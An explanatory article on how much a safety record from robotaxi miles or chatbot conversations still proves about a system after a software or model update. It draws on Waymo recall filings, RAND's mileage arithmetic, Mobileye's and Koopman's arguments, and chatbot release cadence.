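# How much a safety record still counts after a software or model update

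## What does a safety record prove, and why does an update disturb it?

A safety record is a count of failures over an amount of use. Robotaxi companies publish crashes and miles driven, and developers of AI chatbots can count wrong or harmful answers across conversations. Both are deployment evidence, meaning they show how a system behaved in real traffic or with real users rather than in a laboratory. But developers keep replacing the software, so a long record usually combines results from many versions, each a fixed state of the driving software or language model. Most of those versions are no longer in service, so it is not obvious how much of the record is evidence about the version running today.

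Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has covered 10 million miles without injuring anyone, and the operator then installs new software in every car. The engineers meant the update to make the cars safer, and the sensors and streets stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City, University of London, describes nearly this case in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a set of lecture slides on autonomous vehicles, and asks whether the upgraded car now has zero experience. He thinks it would be crazy to say yes. It is harder to say how much the old driving does prove.

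### From clean miles to a statistical claim

Suppose first that nobody touches the software. Write p for the failure rate, here the chance of an injury in any one mile. The chance of finishing one mile without an injury is 1 − p. If what happens in one mile has no effect on the next, the chance of finishing n miles is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−pn). A long clean run is therefore surprising if p is large. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would have given a run this clean less than a 5% chance. The boundary lies where e^(−pn) = 0.05, and solving for n gives:

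n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Supporting a claim of "at most one failure per million miles" with 95% confidence takes about three million miles of exposure (the amount of operation over which someone counts failures) without a failure. The fleet's 10 million miles without an injury support a claim of at most about one injury per 3.3 million miles, at the same confidence level.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were worse than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. The figure describes how hard the test was to pass, not the probability that the fleet is safe, which would also depend on what one had reason to believe before the test.

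*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known use of the formula, applying it to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives n = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

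The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Once deaths occur, the fatality rate has to be estimated from a handful of events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet's fatality rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of a statistically significant result, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. They concluded that developers could not prove safety through driving alone.

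Reliability engineers had found the same limit much earlier. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. They derive that after a failure-free period of length t₀, the chance of a further failure-free period of length t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). In the taxi example, 10 million clean miles give only even odds that the next 10 million will also be clean, and a 10% chance for the next 90 million. To predict much further ahead than the length of the record, an observer needs strong beliefs from other sources, such as knowledge of the design, and must be able to defend them.

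### The assumption of a constant rate

These calculations use the same p for past and future miles. Zhao and colleagues write that the RAND calculation suits a vehicle that does not change, in conditions that stay statistically the same. Littlewood and Strigini call such predictions "essentially sophisticated forms of extrapolation", which work only if the future failure process resembles the one already observed.

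The failure rate after an update may differ from the old version's rate, p. The 10 million clean miles put an upper limit on p, but they limit the new rate only if someone adds a premise connecting the two, such as "the new version is no worse". The old miles cannot supply that premise, so it has to come from the engineers' intentions, tests before release, or new driving.

Applying an old safety record to changed software can require a large assumption even when the change is small. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks the continuity of a steel beam, which generally gets slightly stronger when it is made slightly thicker. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and a short edit can create a new one. They consider even the repair of a known fault a risk, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The only way they see to become confident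 in a fix is to run the repaired software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. They also point out that there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, so it is hard to say how much of one product's history should count for another. They were writing in 1993 about hand-written programs. Retraining a neural network can change millions of numbers at once, so the worry hardly seems weaker now.

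A safety record might still count after some updates. Zhao and colleagues describe a car with a simple safety subsystem, separate from the machine-learned driver, that detects danger and stops the vehicle. If that subsystem prevents most accidents and the updates don't change it, the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. They offer this only as a first approximation. A retrained driver makes different mistakes, so the safety subsystem has to handle a different set of emergencies. They mention an earlier study in which accident rates for autonomous vehicles did look constant over time, but they don't consider that enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

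The rate can also change while the software stays the same, because operating conditions change (the mix of roads, weather, users and requests that a system meets in service). Zhao and colleagues use the same mathematics for a car's move to a new city as for a new software version. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, puts its benchmark for human drivers at 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The rates for Waymo's own cars are much closer, at 0.56 and 0.67. A difficult city therefore doesn't necessarily raise every driver's crash rate equally, but nobody could have known that from the Phoenix miles alone.

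Waymo's published comparison with human drivers is for surface streets, and the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. Its software reportedly could not recognise construction closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). After more than a dozen incidents, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 and updated the software (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026). That November, three cars drove into another closure, and California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways.

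Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that ban alongside the company's record of more than 270 million driverless miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The ban and the record are compatible, because Waymo said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and a good rate on city streets is little evidence of safety in freeway work zones. Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab told Sataua that the vehicles and software change constantly, so today's technology may differ from the technology that drove many of those miles.

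### What an update can change

The software that drives a car has several parts, and an update may change any of them. Perception turns sensor readings into objects such as a cyclist or a cone. Planning predicts what those objects will do and picks a path. Maps show where lanes and signals should be, so a map error can send a car down the wrong lane even if its software hasn't changed. Sensors change too, usually with a new generation of vehicle. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a mix of sensor types as indispensable, and changing that mix alters the input to perception and everything that depends on it.

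The parts also depend on one another. Engineers tune a planner to the way a particular perception system behaves, including its mistakes. If a new perception system reports pedestrians half a second earlier but with more false alarms, the old planner may start braking when no one is there, even though its own code hasn't changed.

A chatbot has a different list of parts that can change. Its weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and a new model replaces all of them. Post-training, the later stage in which the developer teaches the model how to behave, such as when to refuse, changes the weights again. The system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages. Serving software runs the model on the developer's machines, and its settings include the numerical precision and which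 filters check an answer before the user sees it.

The last three don't change the weights. A developer can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon, keep the same product name, and change how the chatbot answers a user in distress. Adding tools also makes new kinds of failure possible. A chatbot that can only write text can't delete anyone's files, so a billion conversations without a deleted file are no evidence about the version that can. The old record has zero exposure to that kind of failure, much as a record of city driving has none to freeway work zones.

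### Common failures and rare ones

In the worst case, an update wipes out the old record entirely. The effort needed to build a new one then depends on how often the failure in question happens.

Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, or about 51 million in a quarter. This fits the "over 4 million miles a week" that Waymo gave in March. At that pace, Kalra and Paddock's mileages would take this long to drive:

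| Failure | US human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles for 95% confidence | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 3 days |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 16 months |

After an update, a fleet can replace its evidence about ordinary crashes within a week. Replacing its evidence about deaths takes more than a year of driving on one version without a death, and developers seldom go that long without another update.

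The first two rows make the fleet look somewhat better than it is, since no fleet of this size goes a week without a crash. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over a week of 4 million miles, that is about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 15, a gap wide enough to show up quickly. After an update, however, it matters more how the new version compares with the previous one. If the new software were 50% worse, the week would bring about 4 crashes instead of 3, which could easily be chance. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, reliably detecting a change of that size takes about 55 million miles, or roughly three months, even if the old rate is known exactly. Injury crash rates therefore take an intermediate amount of time to re-measure, while rates of more frequent failures, such as needless hard braking or a car stalling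 and blocking a lane, can be re-measured in days.

Severe crashes are rare. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or worse in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had 58. That is strong evidence that the versions behind those miles were, taken together, much safer than people in this respect. If an update doubled the rate and stayed in service for two months, or about 34 million miles, the expected number of severe crashes would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. There would still be nearly an even chance of seeing none, and the operator would then replace the version without learning that it was worse.

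The same arithmetic holds for chatbots, with conversations in place of miles. If a model makes some error once in 10,000 conversations, about 30,000 conversations without that error are enough to support a claim that the new version makes it no more often than that. A popular service handles that many quickly. For a failure that happens once in 100 million conversations, the same claim would take 300 million, and someone has to recognise the failure when it happens. A serious crash leaves a police report, but dangerous medical advice may look like any other answer in the transcript, and if the user follows it, the harm happens out of the developer's sight.

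## How much driving or use does one version gather before it is replaced?

The total use behind a version's safety record is roughly its weekly use multiplied by the number of weeks until the next update. Companies are fairly open about weekly use but say much less about how long a version lasts. For versions of driving software, the best public dates come from documents that companies file for other reasons.

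### How often driving software changes

When Waymo recalls its cars, it has to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, which software is at fault, so its recall reports contain release dates. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) mentions a driverless release on 20 December 2023, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions one on 7 November 2024. Those two were almost certainly not consecutive. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions two releases closer together, on 20 August and 5 November 2025, 77 days apart.

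Even 77 days may be longer than a version usually lasts. Waymo describes the November release as a hotfix (an urgent repair) outside its normal schedule, and it may have made other releases in between. Two years earlier, Waymo (2023) wrote that one update could resolve something that had been a challenge "just a couple of weeks ago". Nobody outside the company can say how long a version lasts on average.

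An update also takes time to reach the whole fleet after its release. Waymo stages its rollouts, updating some cars first and then more if no problem appears. The August 2025 release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and the November one took 12 days to reach every affected car. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records an update that rolled out to all the company's driverless vehicles from 16 to 29 June. During a rollout, at least two versions are on the road, and a crash count for the whole fleet combines their crashes.

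Hardware changes more slowly. In February 2026, Waymo launched the sixth generation of its driving system, which has a new radar and other changed sensors (CleanTechnica, *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life*, 2026). The fifth generation stayed on the road. That May, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a recall of 3,791 vehicles from both generations because their software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The two generations evidently share at least some faults, which suggests that they also share a good deal of software.

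In October, Waymo (2026) announced a new version of the Ojai, the vehicle that carries its sixth-generation system, with a silver finish and new seats. This is a new version in the ordinary sense, but there is no obvious reason why these changes would affect how the car drives. The number of versions a safety record covers therefore depends on which changes count as a new version.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes often, although its record is of a different kind because a human driver supervises the car. Volunteers report their drives to a website called the FSD Community Tracker. Roth extracted the tracker's data for a 2026 blog post and found 93 sub-versions, from version 10 to version 14.3. The tracker goes back to late 2021, so a new sub-version appeared about every two and a half weeks. Many made small changes, and not every car received each one.

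Some release counts are less alarming than they sound. In *Eighty-Thousand Pound Robots*, Otis (2024), director of autonomy at the self-driving truck company Kodiak Robotics, said the company made about 500 releases a year. Otis also mentioned about 30 a day, which would come to thousands a year. The two figures may count different things, since Kodiak treats each code change its engineers submit as a small release that could go to the whole fleet. Only three or four releases a year allowed the truck to run without a safety driver on board, and these went through much stricter checks.

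The three or four driverless releases a year matter most as evidence for driverless operation, but even these are each in use for only a few months. Kodiak had 36 vehicles in 2024 and was driving about a million autonomous miles a year. If all those miles had been on driverless releases, each release would have gathered around 300,000 miles before it was replaced. A claim about injuries needs 3.9 million miles without a failure, as the table in the previous section shows. A small operator that releases software slowly may still learn very little about any one version from its driving.

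### What one Waymo version can show

Waymo has far more driving exposure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its fleet reached 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, about ten times the 444 it recalled in February 2024. The fleet drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.9 million a week. *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (El Español, 2026) reports about the same pace in October.

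The table below uses that pace and Waymo's crash rates so far, which are 0.67 injury crashes and about 0.011 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles. The last column compares the mileage with the 275 million failure-free miles needed for a claim about deaths.

| Time in service | Driverless miles | Expected injury crashes | Expected serious crashes | Share of 275 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
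| 2 weeks | 7.8 million | 5 | 0.1 | 3% |
| 11 weeks (77 days) | 43 million | 29 | 0.5 | 16% |
| 17 weeks (3 releases a year) | 68 million | 45 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 1 year | 203 million | 136 | 2.2 | 74% |

If the 11-week version had exactly 29 injury crashes in 43 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for its rate would run from 0.45 to 0.97 per million miles. The whole interval lies well below the human benchmark of 3.77, so one version's own driving could be enough to show that it has far fewer injury crashes than people do. But that driving could not show that the version was no worse than the one before, because the interval includes rates from a third below the old rate of 0.67 to 45% above it.

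Over the 43 million miles driven in 11 weeks, human drivers would have about nine serious crashes by Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's version would probably have none or one. If it had none, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be 0.07 per million miles, a third of the human rate. That would support a reasonable claim that this version is involved in fewer serious crashes than human drivers are. But 0.07 is also more than six times the rate in Waymo's own record, so the new version could be several times more dangerous than the old one and still have no serious crashes in 11 weeks.

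Driving 43 million miles without a death supports an upper limit of about 7 deaths per 100 million miles, while the rate for human drivers in the United States is about 1. Reaching 275 million miles would take more than six such versions in a row, and combining their records would again require assuming that they all fail at the same rate.

Mileage also overstates some kinds of exposure. A version in use only from late August to early November has never driven in February, however many miles it has covered. Some failures, such as letting a rider out in a dangerous spot, can happen only when there is a rider. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half the miles it drives there carry no passenger. Those empty miles count as exposure for pedestrians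 and people in other cars, but rides are the better denominator for drop-off failures. At September's pace, a version in use for 11 weeks would complete about 3.9 million rides in California.

### How often chatbots change

Chatbot developers replace models at least as quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, gaps of 97 and 29 days. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026). By then OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra.

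These gaps are only a rough guide to how long a model stays in use. Developers offer several models at once, and an older one may remain available for months after its successor appears. In a chat app, though, most people use the default model, so changing the default can move a large part of the traffic to another model in a day.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in the year after its launch. A year of conversations labelled "GPT-4o" would therefore cover at least six versions, and the label wouldn't show which version produced each conversation. Businesses that connect their own software to a model can often ask for a dated snapshot, which keeps the weights fixed, but people using the app usually can't.

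Waymo's passengers are in much the same position, since the car looks the same after an update. But a serious fault can lead to a recall, and the recall report shows which releases had the fault. Chatbot developers have no equivalent routine that puts dates on record.

### What one chatbot version can show

Exposure is hardly ever the problem for a popular chatbot. ChatGPT users were already sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 29,000 a second. Using the same rule as for clean miles, and supposing that one version handles all of that traffic or a 1% share of it during a staged rollout, the waiting times are:

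| Failure to rule out | Messages without a failure | All traffic | 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 second | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | 12 days | 3 years |

For common failures, an old record is almost useless after an update, because the developer can easily collect a new one. If a company wants to know whether its new model gets simple arithmetic questions wrong more often than the old one, it can release the new model to a few users and measure the error rate instead of relying on last year's conversations.

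The waiting times in the table hold only if someone notices every failure. Suppose an automated grader reads 100,000 messages a day and a person checks the ones it flags. Reading the 30,000 messages in the first row would then take about seven hours, but reading the 300 million in the third row would take more than eight years. Chatbots get so much traffic that the evidence on one version is limited by how many answers are checked, and for rare failures the version may be replaced long before enough have been.

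Some harms also take time to develop, and having more users doesn't speed them up. If a person becomes dependent on a chatbot over three months of daily conversation, a developer that changes its default model every two months would never observe the whole course of that case on one version. The record of the harm would span several versions, and it would be hard to tell which of them contributed.

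### What Waymo's record adds together

Waymo's headline figures are a pooled record, meaning that they add up miles and crashes from many versions. On the page where it compares itself with human drivers, Waymo divides its 271.3 million driverless miles among five areas:

| Area | Million driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 |
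| Atlanta | 8.6 |

Besides the 82% reduction in injury crashes, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%, and those that injured cyclists 86%. Rear-end injury crashes fell less, by 48%, with 88 against an expected 169. These counts include crashes regardless of fault.

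Waymo says on that page that most of its safety research combines all its driverless miles to date, across software and hardware releases, for three reasons. Mileage has grown so much that recent driving makes up a larger share of the total than old driving. Splitting the data into smaller portions would weaken the statistics. Researchers have also long combined data this way, for example when they estimate the effect of automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers.

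The first reason is correct but incomplete. After nearly six years of driverless operation, the second quarter of 2026 alone accounts for 19% of all the miles, but the other 81% came before April 2026. If a version lasts about 11 weeks, the one in service at the end of June can have contributed at most 16% of the record.

The precedent of emergency braking is weaker. Pooling manufacturers makes sense for measuring the technology's overall effect on road safety, but a person choosing between two cars would want the figures for those two cars, and a Waymo passenger is always riding in the latest version. Waymo more or less accepts this, calling the safety of new releases a slightly different question that is "equally as important" and saying that it checks each release separately before deployment. The company does not claim that 271 million miles prove the current software safe, though people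 who read that figure in a headline may well infer it.

Outsiders can't easily separate the pooled record by version. Waymo's downloadable files give miles by location and crashes by outcome, with further comparisons by crash type (Waymo, 2025). A researcher could compare each crash's date with the few known release dates. But to calculate a version's failure rate, the researcher would also need the miles that version drove, including during weeks when two versions were on the road together.

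### What the average hides

An average over all versions is slow to reflect a change in the newest one. Suppose Waymo's injury crash rate had been 0.67 per million miles up to the end of March 2026 and then doubled throughout the second quarter. The pooled rate at the end of June would have been about 0.80. Against the human benchmark of 3.77, the reported reduction would have fallen from 82% to 79%. If the rate had halved instead, the reduction would have risen to 84%.

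The published figure would have differed by five percentage points between a very bad quarter and a very good one, and a reader could easily take either for noise. Waymo's figures have been steady. Quartz reported that, through March, the reduction was 94% for serious crashes, 93% for pedestrian injuries and 82% for airbag deployments. Three months later, it was 95%, 93% and 82%. El Español took Waymo's latest figures as proof that its advantage does not shrink as it grows. The steadiness is mildly reassuring, but a pooled percentage would look fairly steady in almost any case.

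The pooled average understates how good the current version is if versions improve over time, and overstates it if the latest version is worse. The figure looks nearly the same in both cases. The problem gets worse as the record grows, because each new version makes up a smaller share of the total. Another 50 million miles would increase the record at the end of March 2026 by 23%, but would increase a record of a billion miles by only 5%.

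*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, discusses which stretch of driving a safety study should cover. It says that as mileage accumulates, an all-time record becomes less sensitive to improvements and less relevant to the technology's current performance. The paper mentions only improvements, but the same arithmetic makes the record less sensitive to deterioration.

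They also give three reasons why splitting a safety record by version is hard. First, a version "may never attain the necessary exposure volume" for a rigorous analysis, particularly in the early days of a fleet. Second, it is unclear how much has to change before software counts as a new version. Third, versions often drive in different places. They cite research on an early robotaxi service in San Francisco, which began in areas with less crash risk than the county average. After its commercial launch, it moved towards denser streets, where the risk for human drivers was more than 30% above that average. A new version introduced during such a move could drive better than the old one and still crash more often per mile.

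Academics, insurers and developers together wrote the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a common set of guidelines for these comparisons. It covers a study's quality, its transparency and how to interpret its results. Scanlon and colleagues single out two of its requirements as the most important, both meant to make the comparison between cars and people fair. The crashes of the driverless fleet and of the human drivers must meet the same definition, and the driving behind them must be comparable in place, time and road type. Waymo says its figures are designed to comply with the checklist, and those figures pool every release, so on Waymo's reading a study can follow the checklist without reporting results by version.

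### What happens when someone splits the data

The FSD Community Tracker does report results by version, and it shows what that costs when the data are thin. Its main measure is the number of miles per critical disengagement, which is roughly how far the car goes before the driver has to take over for a safety reason. Roth lists these values with 95% confidence intervals:

| FSD version | Miles per critical disengagement | 95% interval |
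|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | 177 | 48 to 307 |
| 12.5 | 273 | 229 to 317 |
| 13.2 | 444 | 218 to 670 |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 9,138 to 9,388 |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 1,552 to 1,731 |

Version 12.3 might have needed a takeover anywhere from every 48 miles to every 307, a sixfold range. The range for 13.2 is threefold and contains the whole range for 12.5, so the tracker can't show whether 13.2 was better than 12.5.

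The interval for version 14.1 is too narrow to be right. If disengagements happen at random, an interval that narrow would require about 21,000 of them, or almost 200 million miles of driving at one every 9,263 miles, but version 14.1 went only to a small early-access group. Roth calls the interval "extremely wide" in the text, which makes more sense than the numbers in the accompanying code.

Drivers appeared to take over more than five times as often with version 14.2 as with 14.1. Roth argues that this was mostly an artefact of sparse early data, partly because the share of drives without a critical disengagement fell only from 99.8% to 98.9%. But the share with one rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, which is also more than a fivefold increase. Those figures leave out volunteers who drove less than 50 miles. With everyone included, the share for 14.1 is 0.6%, and the increase is less than twofold.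 Since including a few light users can change the result that much, we can't tell from these data whether 14.2 was worse. Roth also compared the same people across versions, which is a better method, but only 17 had usable results for both version 13 and version 14.

A volunteer tracker is a poor model for Waymo, which logs every mile. Scanlon and colleagues describe two options between one all-time average and a separate figure for each version. The first is a rolling window, which covers only the most recent driving, even if that includes a few versions. The second is to keep the whole record but give recent miles more weight. They recommend that researchers choose the window before they see the results, so that they aren't tempted to pick the one that looks best.

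Waymo now drives enough miles for the rolling window to work, at least for injury crashes. A quarter with 50.7 million miles and 34 injury crashes would give a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.94 crashes per million miles. Human drivers would have had around 191 such crashes over the same distance. When the fleet was small, the loss of statistical power was a good reason to pool all the miles. It still is for serious crashes and for breakdowns by city, but it no longer explains why there is only an all-time figure for injury crashes across the fleet.

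NHTSA already asks for more detail than the public gets. In an investigation opened in 2026, it asked Waymo to state which version each car was running during each incident, "at a level of specificity to capture software and hardware updates".

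## Why do critics say that every version is a new system?

Some engineers think a safety record should start again from zero whenever the software changes, and that miles driven on older versions should no longer count. The best-known argument for this comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the death rate for human driving at about one per million hours, and assume that the public will want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. Checking a rate of one death per billion hours takes around a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles. The researchers say any change to the planning or control software would require that much driving again.

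At Waymo's pace in the second quarter of 2026, driving 30 billion miles would take nearly 150 years. The figure is that high mostly because of the target, since a claim to match human drivers on deaths needs only 275 million failure-free miles. A more modest target would require fewer miles, but the company would still have to start again after each update, and Mobileye's reason for that has little to do with the target.

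### Why recorded driving isn't enough

A car's actions change what happens around it. Suppose a recording shows the old software waiting at a junction while a van goes past, and the new planner would have pulled out a second earlier. The van in the recording keeps its speed because its driver was reacting to a car that stayed put. Nobody knows whether the driver would have braked if the car had pulled out. A few seconds later the new car would be somewhere the old car never was, and the recording doesn't show how the traffic there would have behaved.

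Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that developers can test new perception software on old recordings, because whether a camera system spots a pedestrian hardly depends on what the car does next. Only changes to planning and control would then need fresh driving. Yet they also write that "Each change, even of a single line of code, generates a new system" for whoever has to validate it, which sounds much broader. The narrower claim fits their argument better, although it slightly understates the testing that perception updates need. Developers can use old recordings to count the new software's mistakes, but not to see how other drivers would respond once the planner acts on them.

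Simulation seems to offer a solution, because simulated drivers can react. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list exchange among engineers in April 2016, Thomas (2016) raised the problem of recertifying a car after a software change. Mike Ellims answered that Google seemed to rerun all its past driving in simulation.

Mobileye objects that the simulator has to be validated too. A simulator might predict the old planner's accident rate to within one accident per billion hours. But if the new planner behaves in an odd way that confuses human drivers, it might cause an additional accident every 100 million hours. The simulator could miss this because nobody modelled how people react to behaviour the old planner didn't have. Its error would then be ten times the margin proven for the old planner.

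This shows that a simulator's success with one planner doesn't guarantee success with the next, but not that the simulator will usually be wrong, or wrong by much. Mobileye needs a guarantee because its target is so strict that one unmodelled accident per 100 million hours is disqualifying. A much cruder simulator could be enough to check whether a new version still has fewer injury crashes than human drivers, who have almost four per million miles.

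The Mobileye researchers were also promoting their own product, a formal model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It expresses driving rules, such as keeping a safe distance and taking care near blind spots, as mathematics. They say a planner that provably obeys these rules will never cause an accident, although other drivers may still hit the car. They would then need to test perception on only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Promoting RSS gave them a motive to make the statistical approach look hopeless, but their argument about reactions doesn't depend on whether RSS works.

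RSS also makes Mobileye's position less absolute than the sentence about a single line of code suggests. A proof about every planner that obeys the RSS rules would still hold after an update, as long as the new planner obeys them too. Mobileye therefore accepts that some safety evidence can outlast a version, and denies only that miles driven can. But the RSS guarantee is narrower than a crash record. An update that made a car brake in ways other drivers didn't expect could cause more rear-end collisions without the car being at fault under the rules, and Waymo's published counts would include those collisions.

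### When nobody can read the change

The argument so far applies even to software written entirely by hand, but machine learning adds another difficulty. A reviewer can compare two versions of hand-written code, see which lines differ and trace which functions use them, but comparing a model before and after retraining produces a very long list of slightly different numbers.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) contrasts retraining with established practice for safety-critical systems, in which engineers change as little as possible and document each change so that others can check it. Developers of learned systems retrain often, and retraining produces no record of the changes that others could directly use to check them.

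The developer knows what the retraining was for, which helps a reviewer check for the intended improvement but not find what the retraining may have made worse. Engineers might add thousands of recordings of cyclists at night because the car was slow to notice them. But the same weights also help the car recognise pedestrians and parked lorries, and training adjusts them in whatever way improves the overall score, so the car could get better at noticing cyclists and worse at recognising pedestrians or lorries.

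Testers also can't rely on guessing what might have changed. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, imagine a car that has learned, from a coincidence in its training data, to use shirt colour to predict whether a person will step into the street. Testers would probably vary the pedestrian's size, clothing and surroundings without treating shirt colour as important. If retraining created such a link, their tests could easily miss it.

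One answer is to put a simple, fixed safety monitor next to the learned driver, as Zhao and colleagues suggested. If the monitor resolves 99% of dangerous situations, an assessor could multiply the remaining 1% by the rate at which the driver gets into danger, and repeat the calculation after each update. Terrosi and colleagues call this solution illusory, because the 99% depends on which dangers the driver creates. As an invented example, suppose the old driver gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles and the monitor resolves 99, leaving one crash. The retrained driver gets into only 50, but they are stranger, and the monitor resolves 48. The car now crashes twice as often, even though the driver gets into danger half as often.

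They looked for this effect in simulation. They saved a neural-network driver at successive stages of its training and ran each version on the same trips. Whenever a trip ended in a crash, they replayed the driver's exact actions and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds, to see whether it would have prevented the crash. Further training could make the monitor less effective, and it could make the driver safer but the whole car less safe. The simulated car was primitive and its driver only partly trained, so the experiment shows that the effect is real but not how often to expect it in a commercial fleet.

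### What Koopman asks for

Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says companies should "reset the odometer" for incident data after major updates (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). He says nobody can know whether bad software will turn the car into "a death machine" next Tuesday.

His more technical writing adds conditions. Koopman, Kane and Black say that it is generally inappropriate to count driving done before the last change that can affect safety-relevant behaviour as evidence of safety. If road testing is the only evidence that a fix has not introduced a new fault, the testing has to start again from zero after every fix. But they allow for arguments that combine driving with rigorous engineering analysis. They reject the assumption that a small change is harmless, except possibly where a very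 rigorous analysis supports it.

They also criticise developers who discount old failures on the grounds that engineers have since fixed them. A developer that does this while still counting all the old miles benefits twice from the same period of driving. If the software has changed so much that a crash in March no longer matters, it is hard to see why the developer should still count that month's crash-free miles.

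In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) call adding up miles across software upgrades problematic. They are more worried that the same computer drives every car. A person who becomes a worse driver affects one car, but a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet before the company reverses it. An average over many miles is a poor guide to that kind of risk because the crashes would happen close together.

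In an undated podcast interview, the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman conceded roughly that after a billion miles, with perhaps 10, 20 or 50 mishaps spread over many versions, a company could argue that its record reflects how well it controls changes to its software. He thought this might be a credible argument, but that Waymo, which had then driven about 25 or 30 million miles, was nowhere near being able to make it.

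The evidence would then be more about the company that makes the updates than about any one version, which is appropriate for some decisions. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a rebuttal of Zipper's article, points out that cities have to decide whether to allow Waymo in particular. A city that lets Waymo operate is accepting versions that don't exist yet, so it has good reason to care how the last few dozen turned out. A passenger getting into a car the morning after an update wants to know whether that particular version is safe.

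Even for the city, though, the record is weak evidence against a rare, disastrous release. Suppose Waymo has replaced its software every 11 weeks for six years, or about 28 times, without a disaster. By the same formula as for clean miles, this supports the claim that at most about one release in ten is disastrous. If Waymo had released a version every two weeks, the limit would be about one in fifty, but there would be more releases each year, so in both cases the limit on the chance of a disaster in the coming year is about 40%. The true chance is presumably far lower, but the evidence for that comes from tests and staged rollouts.

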